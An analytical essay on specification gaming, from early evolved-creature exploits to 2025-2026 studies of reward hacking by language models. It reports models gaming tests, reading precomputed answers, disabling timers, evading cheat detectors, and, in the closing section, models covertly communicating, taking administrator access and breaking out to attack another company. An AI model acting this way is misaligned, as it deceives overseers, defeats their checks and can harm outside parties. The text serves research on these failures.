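### Evidence for AI risk

Tufts University's notice for the talk *Paradigms of AI alignment* says that Krakovna has worked on various alignment problems but is "often best known for" her database of examples. She also used the database as evidence in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, where she called the evidence for specification gaming strong and cited more than 70 examples, along with cases from human systems. She was much less confident about another part of the argument for AI risk, saying she had seen no convincing evidence so far that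 language models pursue goals.

When LessWrong reviewed its best posts of 2018, one user valued the list for its real cases with sources. Another, commenting under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, called concrete examples "a valuable shortcut" and a "proof of concept" of something going wrong. A third enjoyed the examples enormously but didn't rate the post as important, because it seemed obvious that systems would behave like this.

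The forum's automatic record of links gives a rough idea of how often people there used *Specification gaming examples in AI*. By July 2026, 13 other posts and six comments had linked to it. Their subjects range from whether OpenAI's work increases existential risk to an experiment in which language models had to administer electric shocks. Nineteen links in eight years is fewer than one might expect for a post that a user saw "referred to a lot", but the record excludes conversations and links that go directly to the spreadsheet.

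*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from September 2026, uses the early examples as part of a larger argument. Rogero wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The report's history of reward hacking begins with the boat race, the hovering hand and the simulated body that scooted along the ground instead of walking, and cites only the DeepMind article for them. Almost everything after that is about language models in 2025 and 2026.

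Rogero uses the three cases as the start of a progression "from straightforward exploits, to deliberate cheating, to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks". In Rogero's account, the early systems found high-scoring behaviour "more or less by accident", whereas recent models reason explicitly about how to fool a grader. The report gives plenty of evidence for the later stages, but its evidence for the first is weaker because DeepMind chose those cases to illustrate different causes of gaming and had no reason to pick ones typical of their time.

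Small changes to the examples remain in the retelling. The boat collects "powerups", as in Irpan's essay, and the hand "fools a human observer". Rogero also gives a study of pneumonia models as an example of reward hacking. The models recognised which hospital a chest x-ray came from. The master list once had a very similar entry, which was later removed.

### The same few examples

Some examples come up again and again in this material:

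| Example | Used by |
|---|---|
| Creatures that eat their offspring | PeerJ's copy of the *Wired* sidebar, *How AI Agents Cheat*, Big Think, *A.I. gone wrong* |
| Creatures bred for speed that fall over | Colyer, AI Weirdness, Big Think, *A.I. gone wrong* |
| Aircraft landing program that exploits overflow errors | Colyer, AI Weirdness, Mind Matters, *A.I. gone wrong* |
| Flipped Lego brick | Google DeepMind, Shah and Krakovna, Hasegawa-Johnson, Rational Animations |
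| Hovering robot hand | Google DeepMind, PeerJ's copy of the *Wired* sidebar, Rogero, Rational Animations |
| Boat race | Google DeepMind, CSET, Rogero |

The press favoured the first three in 2018, and each is funny or gruesome when told in a single sentence. Since 2020, the last three have appeared more often in courses and reports. All three are in the DeepMind article. They are also easy to explain, and each has a short video or picture that shows the failure.

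Teachers have good reasons to reuse a few clear cases, but students who read only the article will see just a handful of the spreadsheet's 60 or so examples, mostly simulated robots and a video game. They will miss the work on program repair and circuit design, and most of the evidence that people had been running into this problem since the early 1990s.

They will also miss several of the cases that most resemble current worries about language models, such as Ofria's organisms that played dead and CycleGAN's hidden information. Neither case required the system to understand anything, but the exploits were not straightforward, so a history that starts with the boat and the hand makes early specification gaming look simpler than it was.

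## What argument do the lists support, and how far does it go?

In her retrospective, Krakovna wrote that the master list helped her argue that safety problems are hard and need general solutions. People who saw a single example tended to reply that "you can just close the loophole". When she showed them 50, they could more easily see that this approach doesn't scale.

She made the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

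1. Any one loophole looks obvious once somebody has found it, and so does the repair.
2. Fifty loopholes are much less obvious, so designers can't expect to think of all of them in advance.
3. A designer who closes loopholes one at a time closes only those that somebody has already found.
4. Closing them one at a time therefore doesn't scale, and designers need methods that prevent gaming in general.

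Krakovna doesn't state step 3, but the argument needs it.

Step 1 is easy to accept. Anyone who hears that a robot arm was rewarded for the height of a brick's underside can see that it might tip the brick over, but the researchers who wrote the reward did not expect it. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this hindsight when judging the experimenters in the anthology. The LessWrong user who thought the whole list was obvious may have been right that some system would always find some loophole, but a designer who knows that still doesn't know which loophole to close.

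The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 4. The examples come from about as many projects as there are examples, so nobody had to close 50 loopholes in one system. Most of the designers found one or two, closed them and carried on. The length of the list shows that loopholes vary a great deal, and that a designer can't just rely on a checklist from another project. It doesn't show that any one system has more loopholes than its designers can close.

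The argument also does not show that a general solution exists. Learning from human judgement is more general than writing a reward by hand, but the master list includes failures of that method too, such as the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera.

### The anthology's advice

Lehman and colleagues draw more modest lessons from many of the same cases. They advise practitioners to be more sceptical of their own fitness functions and to expect evolution to reveal one mistake after another. They say designers should ask, as an adversary would, how a system could exploit decisions that seem harmless, and should watch the solutions run, because a high score may come from a bug in the simulator.

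Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment is an example of this suspicion. He was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and he expected it to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were applying a force too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

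Krakovna presents repeated rounds of fixes as the approach that fails, but Lehman and colleagues treat them in the anthology as a normal part of the work. They even see a benefit, since an exploit can expose a simulator bug that would otherwise have remained. They add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do but still get comical results from new simulations. Lehman and colleagues don't test whether designers who follow their advice write better fitness functions.

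### Two repair histories

The best evidence on whether patching works comes from cases where someone repaired the same system more than once. Lehman and colleagues describe two such cases in some detail.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms could copy themselves faster by performing computing tasks, and they evolved to play dead when he tested their speed. He changed the test to use the same random mixture of inputs that the main population received. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of skipping it during the test. The system tested only new mutants, so an organism that passed once was not tested again.

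Ofria's final fix tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main population, where he wanted to control them, so it did not depend on a separate test.

William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms went worse. Its fitness function was the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put every atom at the same point, so the researchers patched the model. They gave up when the next result violated a different physical law.

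The researchers had no equivalent of Ofria's last repair. They wanted an arrangement that obeyed all the laws of physics, but the search's only automatic check was the model, and each patch corrected the model in one place. The tests the model had passed before presumably covered arrangements that a physicist would consider, and nothing restricted the algorithm to those.

Krakovna's argument fits the carbon story better than it fits Ofria's. But the physicists stopped after one patch, so nobody knows whether a few more would have been enough. Other repairs have also led to new exploits. Peter Krcah, for example, bred simulated creatures to jump, but at first they scored well just by being tall. After he changed how he measured a jump, they found a second way to score without jumping. These cases show that a sensible repair can fail. They also suggest that patching is more likely to succeed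 when the designer can measure the desired outcome directly, although two detailed histories are too few to establish a rule.

### Researchers fixed most of the exploits

One possible objection to Krakovna's conclusion is that most of the stories end well. Karl Sims also bred creatures to swim and jump. Some swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, which exploited errors in how the simulator calculated motion. Some jumpers knocked two of their corners together, which set off a bug that threw them into the air. Sims patched both faults, and his creatures then evolved many realistic ways of moving.

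Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. Their simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells, so the robots evolved to be tiny. They could sink into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out, which let them vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, adjusted the time steps and increased the damping on contact with the ground. Lehman and colleagues also say that a better fitness function or a ban on certain behaviour eventually closed all of GenProg's loopholes.

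In the recorded cases, patching looks like ordinary debugging and usually works. But researchers can repair or list only the exploits that somebody has noticed, so a published robot or circuit that gamed its objective without anyone realising is on neither list. We therefore can't infer much about the unrecorded cases from the high rate of repair among the recorded ones.

The failures also did little harm. Sims could correct his simulator and run it again, which isn't possible when a system has already lost someone's money or harmed a patient. This is a good reason to want something better than patching where mistakes are harmful or hard to see. But that reason depends on high stakes, which almost none of the listed cases have. The objection holds for a simulation that researchers can watch and rerun.

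### Neither list has a denominator

Both collections were selective, and neither counts the projects in which a system did what its designer wanted. The master list would therefore look the same whether the 50 or so works behind it came out of 500 projects, which would mean gaming turned up in 10% of them, or out of 500,000, which would mean 0.01%.

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the diversity and abundance of their stories that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception", though they leave measuring it to a future survey. The 90 submissions to the anthology suggest that many researchers in the field have such a story. But people without one had no reason to answer the call, and the submissions don't show how many experiments went as planned. The surprises also include successes, so even a good estimate of how often surprise occurs would not show how often gaming does.

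The lists can support some useful claims without showing how often specification gaming occurs. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee the intended result. Several dozen cases show that the problem isn't limited to one algorithm, simulator or laboratory, since it has appeared in robotics, program repair, circuit design and systems that learn from human judgement. Choosing the most striking cases doesn't weaken either claim, as long as the cases are real.

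The claim that repairing loopholes "doesn't scale" is of a different kind, because researchers can test it only by counting how many loopholes remain after each repair and comparing how many weaker and stronger systems find.

### Small systems and funny failures

Most of the systems on the lists were simulated robots, game players or small programs. A reader might reasonably think that they gamed their objectives because they didn't understand what people wanted, and that a system that understood its instructions would behave better.

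The most direct evidence against this is in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR points out that the agent in the boat race could not have known that it was gaming anything, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. Language models do have such knowledge. In one task, METR asked o3, a model from OpenAI, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched memory for the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

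In some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. But the first case shows that understanding the designer's intention doesn't always prevent gaming. It also differs from the problem on the lists, because Krakovna's argument is about designers who fail to foresee a loophole, whereas o3 could recognise this exploit as unwanted and used it anyway.

METR described the cheating it had seen as "relatively benign (if annoying)" because the models were open about their methods and the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways.

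### Counting instead of collecting

Since 2025, several groups have measured how often language models game their tasks. Their figures range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers count.

METR found that an early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, the rate was at least 30%, more than 43 times higher. o3 gamed every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests the rates may differ because RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring function, because its tasks were harder, or because the software around the model was different.

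Even these figures may be too low. On RE-Bench, people looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run of the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, another language model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. When METR compared the two screening methods on an older model, the methods together caught five real cases, but neither caught all five.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It ran one task 20 times with each version of the instructions and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to game the task. Rogero reproduces the results:

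| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of these requests solved the problem on this task. With only 20 runs each, the gap between 80% and 95% is three runs, too few to show that asking for honest methods makes things worse.

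Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made cheating easier to detect by setting programming tasks that models could pass only by cheating. They took existing tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Models were told to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a mistake.

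GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when the researchers changed one expected result. When they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, it cheated on 54%. On shorter programming problems with one changed result, it cheated on only 2.9%.

Here the wording of the instructions mattered greatly. On short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. One likely reason this differs from METR's result is that the strict prompt gave the model the alternative of stopping to explain the fault. A similar change worked on the larger software tasks. When the researchers let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%.

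These rates describe what models do when honest work can't succeed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often they take a shortcut when an honest solution exists. In one task, a model has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention and copied them in two steps.

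Thaman tested 13 models and found rates of gaming from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same basic design and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mostly on imitating example answers. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference in rates.

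The smaller figures need some caution. Thaman gave each model ten versions of each six-step group of tasks, or 60 scored steps per group. One exploit in 60 would be 1.7%, but the paper gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% in every group. Those rates can't come from that sample alone, though the calculation may have included other runs. The large gap between V3 and R1-Zero is more convincing than the small differences.

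*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tests the effect of training by comparing four pairs of models, where the later model in each pair had gone through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The tests cover eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a model acting as a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it omits the link more often for angry customers.

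Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% relative to the earlier model. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings and sometimes couldn't have gamed them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar change within one model, which came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training continued.

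In both comparisons that start with DeepSeek-V3, the later model has a higher rate, but the size of the increase differs greatly. Thaman's rate for R1-Zero is about 23 times the rate for V3. In the eight-setting study, the rate for R1, a related model, is 56% higher than V3's. The two comparisons use different later models and different tests, so neither figure can be taken as the general effect of reinforcement learning.

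### Do more capable models game more?

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind expected stronger algorithms to find more intricate loopholes. That doesn't necessarily mean those algorithms will exploit loopholes more often, and studies of this question disagree.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where they could read and edit the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 larger tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel. It compared each program's score on tests the model could see with its score on hidden tests that combined the same features, and it treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking.

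| Study | What counts as gaming | Finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | More capable models generally cheat more, but newer Claude models cheat less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Gabor and colleagues | Writing in the test answers or altering the tests | No significant trend over time, but a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models |
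| Zhao and colleagues | Scoring better on visible tests than on hidden ones | More capable models have smaller gaps |

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose a weak model writes a database in which every feature works alone but some fail in combination. The model would have a large gap in SpecBench even if it wasn't gaming the tests. Krakovna's rule that a case must be clearly a hack, and not just a poor solution, would exclude that program. SpecBench also found behaviour that would easily meet her rule, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But the average gap includes both kinds of case, so the finding that weaker models have larger gaps may partly mean that they write worse software.

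Gabor and colleagues raise a different concern. Their set of problems stayed the same while the models improved, and a model that can solve a problem gains less by gaming it. Gaming may therefore have shifted to harder tasks outside the benchmark. Thaman's results support this. The two Claude models that never gamed the standard tasks gamed harder versions in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, and none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but the pattern across all the models is strong.

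Capability clearly isn't the only influence on gaming. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the standard tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, but their rates of gaming were 0% and 11.8%. How developers train a model probably explains much of this difference. A low rate in one test doesn't show that a model will have a low rate in another. Rogero cites a later METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

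Giving the same model more time to think also has mixed effects. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, all six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more overall at high effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

### Does patching scale?

These newer studies also test Krakovna's conclusion more directly than the lists could. Thaman made the tasks harder to exploit by restricting file access, protecting the scoring code and checking intermediate steps. Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. This result strongly supports patching, and it took a few general precautions rather than a separate fix for each exploit. Thaman still expects diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

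Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating almost to zero by hiding the tests from the models, but the models did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests preserved more of their performance, but they could still write programs that recognised particular tests.

METR warns against another common fix, training a second model to detect cheating and penalising whatever it catches. This discourages obvious cheating but rewards any cheating the detector misses. Ofria's first two attempts had the same weakness, because deleting the organisms that failed his test favoured those that passed it and copied themselves faster outside it. METR prefers to use the detector to find faults in the scoring function and correct them, although it says this is harder.

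A recent case at OpenAI closely resembles Ofria's. According to Rogero, the company's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other and later with administrator access. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July 2026, then removed the access, patched the faults and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

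This case is a counterexample to the complaint that the failures are always small and funny, and it shows that a patch can fail when the stakes are high. But Rogero chose it because it was alarming, just as the anthology's organisers chose their stories because they were surprising. Thaman's experiment is a better guide to what patching usually achieves, at least for the kinds of exploit that people already know how to detect.
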